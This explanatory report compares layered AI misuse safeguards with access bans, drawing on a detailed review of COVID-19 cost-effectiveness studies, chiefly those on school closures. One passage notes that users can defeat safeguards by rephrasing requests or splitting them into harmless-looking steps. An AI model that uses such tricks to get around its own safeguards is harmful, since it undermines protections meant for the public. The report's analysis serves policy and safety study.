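# What pandemic cost-effectiveness studies show about AI misuse safeguards and access bans

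## The two policy choices being compared

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model that helps a chemist plan an experiment, or an engineer find a flaw in a program, can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. When a model could give someone real help in causing grave harm, its developer and the governments with power over it can either leave it available to the public behind several safeguards or withhold it from most people.

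Governments faced a similar choice in 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading and no vaccine existed. They could combine masks, testing, contact tracing and limits on gatherings, or close schools and workplaces for months, and many did some of both. More than 90 countries or territories asked about half of the world's population to stay home, and nationwide school closures affected over 1.5 billion students, according to the systematic review *Lessons from past pandemics*. In *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Irons and Raftery (2025) estimated that a steady combination of measures without school closure would have cost US society less and saved more lives than what the states did.

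That result favours AI safeguards over AI bans only if the pandemic measures are similar enough to the AI measures.

### The measures on each side

A non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) is a measure other than a drug or vaccine used against an epidemic. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017), the planning document of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), groups NPIs into measures taken by individuals, such as staying home when ill and washing hands; measures taken by communities, such as closing schools and cancelling mass gatherings; and cleaning frequently touched surfaces. Irons and Raftery worked with 11 NPIs recorded in the US in 2020, including school and workplace closures, stay-at-home orders, face coverings, testing, and contact tracing (finding the people whom an infected person may have infected).

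A misuse safeguard stops or deters people from using an AI model to cause harm while leaving other use open. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. They can also monitor accounts for signs of malicious use and shut down the offending ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these, as well as removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Layered safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth, combine several such measures so that one can catch what another misses.

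An access restriction keeps a whole model from the public or from a large class of users. A developer can decline to release a model, or offer it only to organisations that it has vetted. A government can force a withdrawal, as the US government did with two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes a related but slightly different distinction between usage restrictions, which make a model hard to use for certain purposes, and user restrictions, which limit what certain people can access. Refusing service to known scammers and admitting only vetted institutions both restrict users, but this report counts the first as a safeguard because it leaves the model open to nearly everyone else, and the second as an access restriction.

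Many policies fall between full release and no release. Under the scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone could use deliberately limited models anonymously, people who register and identify themselves could use substantially stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier. The scheme is meant to avoid both giving everyone unrestricted access to each more capable model and locking down harmless systems out of worry about dangerous ones. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are at the open end of the range. Their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges this last limitation while arguing against restricting access.

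### What a cost-effectiveness analysis does

A cost-effectiveness analysis compares policies by their cost per unit of harm prevented, such as dollars per death prevented. *Lessons from past pandemics* repeats an estimate that, for H1N1 influenza, contact tracing cost $2,260 per death prevented and school closure cost $9,860,000.

Figures like those assess each measure on its own, but a government usually has some measures in place already. It needs to know the incremental cost, which is the extra cost of adding one measure to those it already has, compared with the extra harm that the addition prevents. Suppose a city expects 1,000 cases of food poisoning next year. Inspecting kitchens would cost $1 million and halve the number of cases. Shutting every street stall would also halve it, but would cost $10 million, mostly in lost trade. On its own, the shutdown would prevent 500 cases at $20,000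 each. If the city already inspects kitchens, the shutdown would prevent only 250 of the remaining 500 cases, at $40,000 each. A city willing to pay up to $30,000 to prevent a case should therefore shut the stalls only if it has no way of inspecting kitchens.

In discussing earlier pandemic models, Irons and Raftery point out that an analyst who studies only one policy tacitly assumes that no other is available, and may call the policy cost-effective for that reason alone.

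With a contagious disease, the incremental cost of a measure can also fall when another is already in place. NPIs act on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when that number is below 1. In the simplest textbook model, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 infects about 94,000 people in a town of 100,000 if nobody intervenes. If two measures each halve the reproduction number, either one alone brings it down to 1.5 and total infections to about 58,000. Both together bring it to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. The same measure therefore prevents about 36,000 infections when used alone and about 58,000 when added to the other, so each prevented infection costs less.

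(Irons and Raftery use the term "cost-effectiveness" a little loosely. They put a dollar value on deaths and infections, add the cost of the measures, and search for the policy with the lowest total. Many economists would call that a cost-benefit analysis. The distinction has a practical consequence for anyone borrowing the method, who needs a price for the harm as well as a count of it.)

### What "layered" and "blunt" run together

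The contrast between layered safeguards and blunt bans mixes up how many measures a policy uses, how many people each measure affects, and how much each measure costs per person.

A mask mandate applies to everyone and is cheap. Irons and Raftery put its cost at $2.24 per person per week, or about $9 for four weeks. Contact tracing is targeted at infected people and those they have met, and costs about $66.50 per case. School closure is both broad and costly. Irons and Raftery assume that four weeks of it cost 0.2% of US GDP, or roughly $130 per inhabitant, in parents' missed work alone. The $130 excludes children's lost learning, which they count as a far larger loss.

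AI measures vary in the same ways. A classifier that screens every request applies to everyone, like a mask mandate, but most users never notice it. It burdens the people whose legitimate requests it blocks by mistake (false positives). Closing the accounts of apparent wrongdoers is more like contact tracing, although finding them requires monitoring everyone. Limiting a model to vetted organisations denies everyone else any use of it.

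How much a closure or ban restricts depends partly on its design. *Economic Evaluation of Individual School Closure Strategies* modeled the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong and found that closing individual schools was more cost-effective than closing a whole district or the whole system. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a similarly narrow restriction for AI systems that design drugs, which can also design poisons. It would limit access to that dangerous capability and leave the rest of the system in use. The developer would keep the system on its own servers and block any compound above a set level of toxicity. Researchers who need such compounds, for instance to develop countermeasures, could apply for approval.

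Planners who wrote about layered measures included closures among them. In its *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), the CDC recommended the "early, targeted, layered" use of NPIs, which for the most severe pandemics included sending students home for up to 12 weeks. It expected that milder pandemics would not need this. *Modeling targeted layered containment of an influenza pandemic in the United States*, which simulated a population like Chicago's, also counted school closure among the layers. The optimal policy that Irons and Raftery derived keeps what they call "relatively blunt instruments", a bundle of six distancing measures that includes stay-at-home orders, and closes workplaces when a new wave arrives. They found that one expensive measure was not worth adding to a long list of others, which is a much narrower finding than that layered measures are better than bans.

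The AI choice has the same structure. Bengio and colleagues list user vetting, staged release and defence in depth as ways to reduce risk, and a developer can use all of them on the same model. The more precise question is therefore whether withholding a model would prevent enough harm, beyond what its existing safeguards prevent, to justify what its users would lose.

### What the inference would need

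Irons and Raftery make no claim about AI. Bengio and colleagues explain defence in depth for AI by comparing it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infection. The comparison supports the idea that imperfect measures can add up, but it doesn't show whether they add up to enough or what a ban would cost. Applying the 2025 result to AI would take an argument that specifies how to measure harm, the effect and cost of each intervention, and how the effects combine. That argument would then need to be tested.

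Harm is easier to define than to count. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as the common unit. For each route of attack they multiply three quantities:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm done by a success. They calculate the product once with AI and once without it, and the difference is the harm attributable to AI. It depends on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with other available tools. For cyberattacks they can at least anchor the baseline, to an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons they judged the evidence too thin to support a figure at all. An analyst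 of COVID-19 has death counts to work from.

The AI evidence is poorest on the effect of each measure. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how a developer releases a model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for open weights. A comparison between safeguards and access restrictions depends heavily on this factor, but the values they use are illustrative assumptions, and they rate the evidence behind it as the weakest in their model.

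An estimate of the effect would also have to account for substitution, in which blocked users switch to another model or tool that serves the same purpose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of decisions about open-weight release, shows that withholding a model can give defenders time to prepare, but only if they move quickly relative to adversaries looking for a substitute. In one worked case, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, and a one-year head start succeeds with a probability of about 11%.

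Anderljung and Hazell propose a test called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It works out to the harm a measure prevents divided by the value of the legitimate use it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure. The value of lost use is hard to estimate because a blocked request, unlike a mask or laboratory test, has no market price, and its value depends on what the person would have done with the answer. Some losses also fall on people who never made a request. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of academics losing access to frontier models, which leaves society less able to examine what those models can do.

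Finally, Irons and Raftery assume that effects on transmission multiply, so two measures that each cut the reproduction number by 50% cut it by 75% together. By the same rule, two AI safeguards that each stop 90% of harmful requests let only 1% through together, provided they fail independently. If every request that gets past one also gets past the other, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, but they also report that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Either trick might defeat more than one layer, and people who find a trick that works will keep using it. AI misuse may also have no counterpart to the threshold that made a further measure so valuable in the town of 100,000, since one person's misuse of a model does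 not ordinarily cause the next user to misuse it.

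## The 2025 cost-effectiveness study of US pandemic measures

For COVID-19, Irons and Raftery could estimate most of the quantities that a comparison of AI policies lacks. They began with estimates of how fast the virus spread in each US state each week of 2020.

### How fast the virus spread

Their epidemic model sorts the people of a state into those who are susceptible, those who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or will die. On average an infected person becomes infectious after 5.5 days and stays infectious for 5. Anyone who is going to die does so about 10.5 days after that. The number of new infections on day $t$ is

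$$\nu(t) = N\,\beta(t)\,S(t)\,I(t)$$

where $N$ is the population, $S(t)$ and $I(t)$ are the shares of it that are susceptible and infectious, and $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which infectious people infect others. Multiplying $\beta(t)$ by the five infectious days gives $R_0(t)$, the reproduction number in a population without immunity. As people recover and become immune, the number in practice falls to $S(t)R_0(t)$.

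Irons and Raftery let only $\beta$ vary over time, so it reflects everything that changed how people met, from a mask mandate to a frightening news report. They fitted the model to each state's reported cases and deaths, allowing for infections that testing missed and for health departments that reported nothing at weekends. They estimated that about 58.5 million people, or 18% of the population, were infected in 2020, and that 0.73% of these infections were fatal. The number of infections is fairly uncertain, but this has little effect on the later steps because deaths make up most of the cost, and the states counted deaths directly.

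### How much each measure slowed it

The next step was to explain the weekly reproduction numbers by the measures in force. Irons and Raftery took the measures from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of government policies, and scaled each of the 11 from 0 (absent) to 1 (the strictest level seen in 2020). Without its terms for random shocks, the regression for a given state is

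$$\log R_0(w) = \log R_0^{\text{base}} + \sum_{k=1}^{11} b_k\,u_k(w) + \text{voluntary caution}(w)$$

where $u_k(w)$ is the strength of measure $k$ in week $w$ and $b_k$ is its effect. They constrained every $b_k$ to be zero or negative, which rules out in advance that a measure could speed up the epidemic.

The regression includes a term for voluntary caution because people stay home when others nearby are dying, whatever the government orders. Without this term, the estimated effects of the measures would include the effect of that caution. Irons and Raftery measure caution by the previous week's deaths and the number of people who had just stopped being infectious. They estimate that at the average rates of 2020 it cut the reproduction number by 11.2%. States also tended to impose several measures at once. The regression separates the measures' effects by using differences in timing between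 states and pulling each state's estimates towards a national average, but the separate effects remain uncertain.

Effects that add on a logarithmic scale multiply on the ordinary scale. The last column of this table therefore starts from the baseline of 2.3 and multiplies by the central estimate of each measure's effect in turn. The final value does not depend on the order of the rows.

| Measure, at full strength | Cut in reproduction number (95% interval) | Reproduction number once added |
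|---|---|---|
| No measures | – | 2.30 |
| Masks | 19.0% (6.1–28.5%) | 1.86 |
| Six distancing measures together | 18.9% (10.9–28.1%) | 1.51 |
| Contact tracing | 6.4% (1.1–16.0%) | 1.41 |
| Workplace closure | 5.3% (0.9–12.5%) | 1.34 |
| Testing | 3.9% (0.6–12.3%) | 1.29 |
| School closure | 8.2% (1.5–20.2%) | 1.18 |

Someone who simply added the percentages would get a cut of 62% and a reproduction number of about 0.9, low enough to end the epidemic. Multiplied, they come to 49%, and the epidemic keeps growing until immunity and fear do the rest. (For all 11 measures at once, Irons and Raftery report a cut of 50.0%, to 1.14. The small difference arises because the central estimates of separate effects don't multiply exactly to the central estimate of the total.)

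School closure alone would lower the reproduction number by 0.19. Added after all the other measures, it would lower it by 0.11, from about 1.3 to about 1.2. This reduction compounds with each round of infection. If each infected person infects 8.2% fewer people on average, the tenth round has about 57% fewer new cases. Irons and Raftery count school closure among the most effective measures they studied, but object to its cost.

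The estimates depend noticeably on the version of the regression. A preprint of the study, *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024), reports three versions. School closure cuts the reproduction number by 12.0% if the regression accounts only for recent deaths, by 8.2% if it also accounts for people who recently stopped being infectious, and by 5.0% if it accounts for new infections as well. The main results use the middle version. Irons's doctoral dissertation, *Statistical estimation and decision-making for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), uses an even earlier form of the model, in which the measures together cut the reproduction number by 58.3% and a year of full lockdown leaves 73,427 deaths, compared with 98,900 in the published paper. School closure was not cost-effective in any version.

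### What counts as a cost

For each state, Irons and Raftery looked for the schedule of measures $u$ that minimises the expected cost per inhabitant:

$$C(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_{\text{NPI}}(u) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t c_\nu\,\nu(t)\right]$$

Here $c_{\text{NPI}}(u)$ is the cost of the measures per person, $c_\nu$ is the cost of one infection, and the expectation averages over the uncertainty in the estimates. A strict measure raises the first term and lowers the second. The search began from eight different starting schedules in each state and kept the cheapest result.

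The risk of death accounts for roughly 85% of the cost of an infection. Policy analysts value such risks using the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $11 million in the US in 2020 dollars. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, so Irons and Raftery use a baseline of $4.47 million per death, based on the average number of years of life lost. Their high case of $10.63 million does not adjust for age. With 0.73% of infections fatal, the baseline gives an expected cost of death of about $32,600 per infection. Medical treatment adds $3,045, a week off work around $700, and the economic effect of other people's fear around $2,000.

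Irons and Raftery price masks, tests and contact tracing at their supply cost, with a test at $100. They treat the six distancing measures as one package that lowers the employment rate by 4%. They assume that workplace closure also lowers it by 4%, and consider 2% and 6% as alternatives. At the US median personal income of about $36,000, a 4% fall is about $1,400 per person over a full year. The costs do not include the discomfort of wearing a mask or the harm to relatives who could not attend a funeral, and Irons and Raftery acknowledge that they leave out effects on mental health.

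The cost of school closure is mostly lost learning, which makes students less productive as adults. As a baseline, Irons and Raftery use an estimate from the economics of education that losing a third of a school year costs a country 9% of one year's GDP. They cap the loss from closures at 0.35 school years, the average pandemic loss found in a review of studies from 15 countries. In a US economy of about $21 trillion, a loss of that size would cost $2 trillion, the figure that drives the study's conclusion.

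Irons and Raftery count no learning loss from the first 16 weeks of closure, because schools are on holiday for about that long in a normal year. "No school closure" in the results therefore means no closure beyond the usual 16 weeks. They add that closing schools briefly in spring 2020 and teaching into the summer might have been worth its cost.

The study calls its $2 trillion estimate conservative, and in some respects it is. Another published estimate puts the cost of losing a third of a school year at 69% of GDP, which would raise the total to more than $15 trillion. The study also leaves out the absences of nurses and doctors who had to stay home with their children. One paper it cites found that those absences could cause more COVID-19 deaths than school closure prevents.

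But the 0.35 school years is what students lost during the pandemic, and closures did not cause all of it. A footnote in the preprint by Irons and Raftery cites evidence that maths scores fell two-thirds as much in US districts with mostly in-person teaching as in mostly remote or hybrid districts. On a crude reading, only a third of the loss, worth about $0.7 trillion, came from keeping schools closed for longer. That is too low for closures as a whole, since the in-person districts had also closed in spring 2020. *Who Paid the Highest Price for COVID School Closures?* (Pedro, 2026) describes an international study of test scores that found relatively limited average losses in advanced economies and a wider gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students. Depending on which of these figures is right, the main cost in the calculation could be a third of the baseline or more than seven times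 as large.

### The five policies

Irons and Raftery then compared five policies for 2020. Full lockdown means every measure at its strictest for the whole year.

| Policy | COVID-19 deaths (95% interval) | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 1.24 million (0.94–1.58 million) | $21,000 |
| Observed: what the states did | 374,600 (337,300–445,200) | $13,800 |
| Observed, without school closure | 456,700 (371,000–626,500) | $10,300 |
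| Full lockdown all year | 98,900 (41,500–201,500) | $11,900 |
| Optimal | 179,700 (95,700–309,900) | $5,800 |

The cost per person includes the value of the lives lost. Doing nothing is the most expensive policy by a wide margin, although it spends nothing on measures.

The best policy was stricter than what most states did, even though it left schools open. Masks, testing, tracing and the full package of blunt distancing measures stayed in force all year, and only workplace closure varied with the waves of infection.

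The table lets us roughly split the improvement over the observed policy, $8,000 per person and about 195,000 lives, into two parts. Reopening schools while leaving everything else unchanged saves $3,500 per person but leads to about 82,000 more deaths. Applying the remaining measures harder, for longer and at better times then saves another $4,500 per person and about 277,000 lives. Anyone using this study to argue against banning an AI model would have to argue just as firmly for strict safeguards, because dropping the ban while leaving weak safeguards unchanged corresponds to only reopening schools, the third row of the table.

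Full lockdown results in about 81,000 fewer deaths than the optimal policy. Although it is the most restrictive option, it also costs less than the observed policy, because learning loss is capped. The observed policy already causes about $2 trillion of learning loss, close to the maximum. Keeping schools shut for the rest of the year adds some missed work for parents but hardly any further learning loss, while the full set of measures cuts deaths by almost three-quarters. In the baseline, the states therefore bore most of the cost of full lockdown without getting most of its benefit.

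Full lockdown costs $6,100 more per person than the optimal policy, or about $2 trillion nationally, even after subtracting $4.47 million for each death it prevents. A planner would have to value preventing a death at about $30 million for the extra restrictions to be worth their cost. Those restrictions include year-round workplace closure, so the figure does not apply to school closures alone.

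### The price of a death prevented by closing schools

For schools alone, Irons and Raftery compare the observed policy with the same policy minus school closure. They estimate that closure saved about 77,200 lives:

$$\frac{\$2\ \text{trillion}}{77{,}200\ \text{deaths prevented}} \approx \$25.9\ \text{million per death prevented}$$

This incremental cost is almost six times the baseline value of a death and more than twice the high value.

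The 95% interval for the cost of school closure per death averted runs from $8.4 million to $156.4 million, mainly because the number of lives saved could be anywhere from 12,300 to 236,000. The lower end is above the baseline value of a death averted, $4.47 million, but below the high value, $10.63 million, which counts an old person's death as much as anyone else's. Closing schools was therefore worth it, given what else the states were doing, only if the high value is right and closure saved close to the largest number of lives in that range. To break even on deaths alone, closure had to save about 447,000 lives at the baseline value or 188,000 at the high one. The result depends as much on how much learning loss closure caused. If it caused only a third of the estimated loss, the central estimate drops to about $9 million per death, which is too expensive at the baseline value but acceptable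 at the high one.

The case against school closure is stronger when the other measures are already at their best. Under the optimal policy, 179,700 people die. If adding a long school closure saved all of them, at a cost of $2 trillion, it would still cost about $11.1 million per death prevented, slightly more than even the high value. A real closure would save only some of them. As with the kitchen inspections and the street stalls, effective cheap measures leave less harm for an expensive one to prevent. This is probably the part of the study most relevant to AI.

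### How much the result depends on the inputs

In the preprint's appendix, Irons and Raftery repeat the search under each of the three regressions with low and high values for a death, for learning loss and for the cost of workplace closure, which gives 24 combinations. Apart from a few outlying states in some combinations, the optimal policy never closes schools, even when a death is valued at $10.63 million and learning loss at its low value. This holds even though school closures may have saved 236,000 lives, because the search minimises average cost over the whole range of estimates and can tighten cheaper measures first.

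Workplace closure is much closer to the break-even point. The optimal strictness falls as closure becomes more expensive or as the value placed on preventing a death decreases. The typical state should not close workplaces at all under the regression that accounts for the most voluntary caution, if the value placed on preventing a death is low and the cost of closure is high.

The ranking of the other policies also changes if learning loss takes its high value and a death its low value. Full lockdown then costs more than what the states did, which costs more than doing nothing. The striking baseline advantage of full lockdown over the observed policy therefore depends on a disputed estimate of what a lost school year is worth.

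Irons and Raftery hold the cost of the distancing package fixed in these tests, arguing that they care about relative costs and can leave one term alone. But their baseline already uses the low values for a death and for learning loss, so the alternatives only make distancing look cheaper by comparison. None of the 24 combinations covers the possibility that a year of stay-at-home orders costs more than a 4% fall in employment, which it might well, given everything the employment figure leaves out. The preprint cites an estimate by Thunström and colleagues that social distancing would save 1.24 million lives at a cost of $7.2 trillion. That is about $5.8 million per life, which is more than the baseline value of a death.

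Evaluating the measures as a package also hides differences between them. By the preprint's estimates, stay-at-home orders cut the reproduction number by 6.1% and restrictions on gatherings by only 1.9%. Since Irons and Raftery had no separate costs for the six measures, they could show that the package was worth having, but not that each measure was. The same problem would arise for AI safeguards tested only as a set.

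The study includes no sensitivity tests on the cost of masks, testing and tracing. Its stated reason is that these measures are so cheap that no reasonable change in cost would matter. That seems right for masks. Even at ten times the price, a mandate would cost about $1,200 per person for a full year, while the difference between no measures and the optimal policy is more than $15,000.

### Why a good ratio is not enough

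Health economists often rank measures by their incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the incremental cost per unit of benefit. Irons and Raftery searched for the lowest total cost instead because, as they explain in the preprint's other appendix, published ratios for the same measure can differ by orders of magnitude. In one review of COVID-19 studies that they cite, the typical ratio was about ten times as high for mask mandates as for school closure, and nearly a thousand times as high for stay-at-home orders. They suspect that many of those studies left out learning loss.

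Even a well-calculated ratio changes from week to week. Irons and Raftery estimate the infections that a policy $u$ prevents on day $t$ as

$$\nu_a(t) = N\,I(t)\,\big[R_e(0,t) - R_e(u,t)\big]$$

where $R_e(0,t)$ is the reproduction number, after allowing for immunity, with no measures in place, and $R_e(u,t)$ is the number under the policy. The benefit is proportional to $I(t)$, the share of people who are infectious at the time. Closing workplaces costs about the same in a quiet week as in the middle of a wave, but prevents far more infections during the wave. This is why the optimal policy varies workplace closure over the year.

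The choice of baseline can also mislead. Irons and Raftery divided the value of the infections each policy prevented, compared with having no measures, by the policy's cost. In the four largest states, every policy scored above 1 for most of the year, including the observed policy and full lockdown with school closures. An analyst who compared each policy only with having no measures would therefore have approved it. School closure fails the cost-effectiveness test only when compared with the same measures without it, or with a better use of the other measures.

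A high ratio doesn't mean a policy is the best one either. In Florida, the observed policy without school closure had nearly the same ratio as the optimal policy by the end of 2020. Because the ratio measures return per dollar, a modest policy can have a high ratio and still fail to prevent many avoidable deaths.

### An optimised policy against a real one

The $5,800 in the table is for a policy computed after the year was over, using the known course of the epidemic and the estimated effects of the measures, while the $13,800 is for what the 50 state governments did at the time. In a statement from the Oxford Department of Statistics, Irons said the real response was not optimal, "and we could not have expected it to be".

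Irons and Raftery argue in the preprint that hindsight about the epidemic itself matters less than one might think. Their regression explains only about 59% of the variation in transmission rates, and early forecasts failed to predict the later waves. But the optimal policy was highly cost-effective in nearly every week, not just over the whole year. A planner who each week chose the measures with the lowest cost for the week ahead would therefore have come close to the best result without a long-range forecast.

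Irons and Raftery note that this argument requires the planner to have reasonable ballpark estimates of what each measure costs and how well it works. Governments had few such estimates in March 2020, when masks and tests were also scarce. The optimal policy also rests on the assumption that people would have obeyed a year of strict rules as well as they obeyed the looser, shorter ones from which the estimates come. Irons and Raftery cite mixed evidence on this. One study found that adherence to distancing declined over 2020 while mask use increased, and another found that the measures in Europe became more effective overall. They judge that fatigue would not make school closure worthwhile, but a large drop in effectiveness could change the conclusion about distancing and workplace closure, which together account for most of the optimal policy's spending on measures.

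## When other pandemic models favour closures

Irons and Raftery studied one disease in one country over one year. Most other economic studies of pandemic measures also favour combining cheap measures and avoiding long closures. But some models favour closures, usually under similar conditions.

### What the reviews found

*Lessons from past pandemics* screened 1,653 papers and kept 62, the latest from April 2020. It concluded that workplace and school closures work but are the least cost-effective of the measures it examined, and that combinations of measures are more cost-effective than single ones. Randomised trials supported only hand-washing and masks. The rest of the evidence came from observational studies and models, and the review did not assess the risk of bias.

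The review's figures of $2,260 per death prevented by contact tracing and $9.86 million by school closure come from a chart by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2017), in *Pandemics*, who compiled results from 18 publications on the 2009 influenza pandemic. School closure is expensive in those studies largely because parents miss work, and it prevented few deaths because the 2009 virus was mild. If the virus had spread in the same way but killed ten times as many of the people it infected, school closure would have cost about $986,000 per death prevented. That would be worth the money, since US analysts value preventing a death at $11 million. But the cost per death prevented by contact tracing would also have fallen tenfold, so school closure would still have cost more than 4,000 times as much per death prevented.

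Madhav and colleagues warn that the figures come from a few studies in a handful of countries. In another chart in the same chapter, based on a different review of 44 studies, no measure, including school closure, costs more than about $1.6 million per death prevented.

Two later reviews add conditions. Vandepitte, Alleman and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness of COVID-19 Policy Measures*, assessed 23 evaluations found in March 2021. They concluded that as the reproduction number rises, the most efficient response is to test more widely and impose several restrictions early and together. They found many flaws in the studies and advised caution. Yeo, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Value of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions for Influenza and COVID-19*, covered 33 evaluations, mostly from rich countries. They found that school closures were generally not cost-effective, except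 in severe pandemics or when combined with other measures. Lockdowns and travel restrictions were cost-effective only when governments imposed them early. They rated the reporting as excellent in only one of the 33 evaluations.

*Cost-effectiveness of preventive COVID-19 interventions* ranked movement restrictions first, with a standardised net benefit of about $21,000, ahead of wider testing at about $11,100. The paper is a network meta-analysis, a method for ranking measures that no single study compared side by side, and it uses evaluations based on real-world data. Movement restrictions are not school closures, and the results varied a lot between settings, but the ranking is evidence against a general rule that blunt measures are poor value.

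Many of the older models also leave out learning loss, the cost that determined Irons and Raftery's result. For *Mitigating Future Respiratory Pandemics in Low-, Middle- and High-Income Countries*, Doohan, Johnson and colleagues found 46 earlier modelling studies of measures against hypothetical respiratory pandemics. Only four counted both the health effects and the cost of closing workplaces, and none counted the long-term loss of learning from closing schools. Results in those studies that favour closing schools are therefore likely to be too favourable.

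### How deadly the disease is

Closing a school for a month costs about the same whether the disease kills one in a hundred patients or one in ten thousand. But the deaths prevented rise in proportion to the fatality rate, so any closure that slows transmission becomes worthwhile if the disease is deadly enough.

Xue, Kristiansen and de Blasio (2012), in *Dynamic modelling of costs and health consequences of school closure*, looked for that level by simulating an influenza pandemic in Oslo, a city of 587,000 people. They modelled closing kindergartens, primary schools and secondary schools, separately and together, for one to ten weeks, and measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. In their baseline, where the virus killed 0.1–0.2% of patients under 65, only closing secondary schools was worth the cost. When the fatality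 rate was ten times as high, close to that of the 1918 influenza, the best policy was to close all three for five to nine weeks, depending on how fast the virus spread. No closure was worth the cost in a pandemic like that of 2009.

Other work puts the threshold in a similar range. *Cost-effective length and timing of school closure during an influenza pandemic* found that closing schools was not cost-effective against the 2009 virus but could be justified against one at least three times as virulent. Bocconi's *The Business Cycle Drives the Spread of Viral Diseases* describes research in which the economist Jérôme Adda used 25 years of French records rather than a simulated pandemic. He found that closing schools substantially reduced common viral diseases but cost more than it was worth.

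The Oslo study also shows how much a closure's value depends on whom it affects. These are the results for eight weeks of closure with a reproduction number of 1.5:

| Schools closed | Parents' lost work | Net cost to society | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary only | none | $0.4 million | 624 | $570 |
| Primary only | $214 million | $183 million | 789 | $232,250 |
| Kindergartens only | $290 million | $271 million | 460 | $588,611 |
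| All three | $504 million | $458 million | 1,771 | $258,490 |

Xue and colleagues assume that children over 12 can stay at home alone, so closing secondary schools doesn't keep any parents from work. Closing the other two as well gains another 1,147 QALYs, at about $400,000 per QALY.

The $570 estimate depends on a very low price for lost learning. Xue and colleagues found no research on how closures affect learning, so they used the tuition fee at a private school, $203 per week, and applied it only to upper secondary students. That comes to about $44 per inhabitant of Oslo for eight weeks. Irons and Raftery estimate a learning loss of $2 trillion, or about $6,000 per American, for 0.35 of a school year. Scaled down to eight weeks and half of the pupils, that would be around $1,700 per inhabitant, which would push the cost of closing Oslo's secondary schools well above $1 million per QALY.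 The cost stays low only if the schools make up the lost weeks during the holidays, as Irons and Raftery assume for the first 16 weeks.

### Adding closures to other measures

Xue and colleagues compared closures only with other closures, so their model could not show whether masks or testing would have achieved the same result at lower cost. Two models summarised in *Lessons from past pandemics* did include alternatives, and they gave opposite results for school closures.

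Perlroth and colleagues simulated combinations of social distancing and antiviral drugs. Against a virus that killed 1% of patients and had a reproduction number of at least 2.1, closing schools was the least cost-effective single measure, at $32,100 per case prevented. Yet the cheapest combination, at $2,700 per case prevented, included school closure, antiviral drugs, and distancing for adults and children. This may be the threshold effect from the town of 100,000, where it took two measures together to stop the outbreak. For milder and less contagious viruses, the same combination without school closure was better value.

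Saunders-Hastings and colleagues modelled a pandemic like the one in 1957 in a population of 1.2 million, which would lose 9,421 years of life if nobody intervened. Masks, hand-washing, voluntary isolation, fewer contacts and antiviral treatment together reduced the loss to 1,607 years, at $6,752 per year saved. Using every available measure, including vaccination and school closure, reduced it to 267 years, at an average of $199,888 per year saved. Going from the first package to the second saves 1,340 more years of life and costs roughly $1.8 billion more, or about $1.3 million per additional year saved. The reviewers attribute the expense to school closure and lost workdays.

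Cheap alternatives therefore weaken the case for closures but do not always eliminate it. If a severe epidemic is still growing despite those alternatives, adding a closure may bring it under control.

### Acting early enough to end the outbreak

Most of these models assume that the epidemic will run its course, and are used to work out how much to slow it. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (Plank, Sushames and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach mitigation and compares it with two stricter ones, suppression and elimination. Under suppression, a government restricts contacts just enough to hold the reproduction number at about 1 while infections are still rare. Under elimination, it keeps the border closed, and imposes strict local restrictions only when an outbreak gets through. Both strategies continue until a vaccine arrives.

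In the model, people's activity $a$ is 1 in normal times and lower under restrictions. Transmission is proportional to $a^2$, because both people in an encounter have cut back. If testing, tracing and isolation multiply transmission by a factor $\alpha$, suppression requires an activity level of

$$a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha R_0}}$$

and each person bears a daily cost of $c_1(1-a) + c_2(1-a)^2$, so each further cut in activity hurts more than the last. Plank and colleagues estimated from New Zealand's experience that $c_1$ is 46 New Zealand dollars, $c_2$ is 36, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. A reproduction number of 1.5 then requires a 9% cut in activity, costing about $4 per person per day. A reproduction number of 3 requires a 35% cut, costing about $21.

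Elimination depends much less on how contagious the virus is. Closing the border costs $33.8 million a day for five million people, or $6.76 each. The model adds an outbreak every 150 days, which goes unnoticed for two weeks and then shuts down a region with 40% of the economy. With a reproduction number of 3, the shutdown lasts about five weeks, and its cost averages out at less than $5 per person per day. Over 600 days, the formulas give these totals per person, in New Zealand dollars:

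| Strategy | Reproduction number 1.5 | Reproduction number 3 |
|---|---|---|
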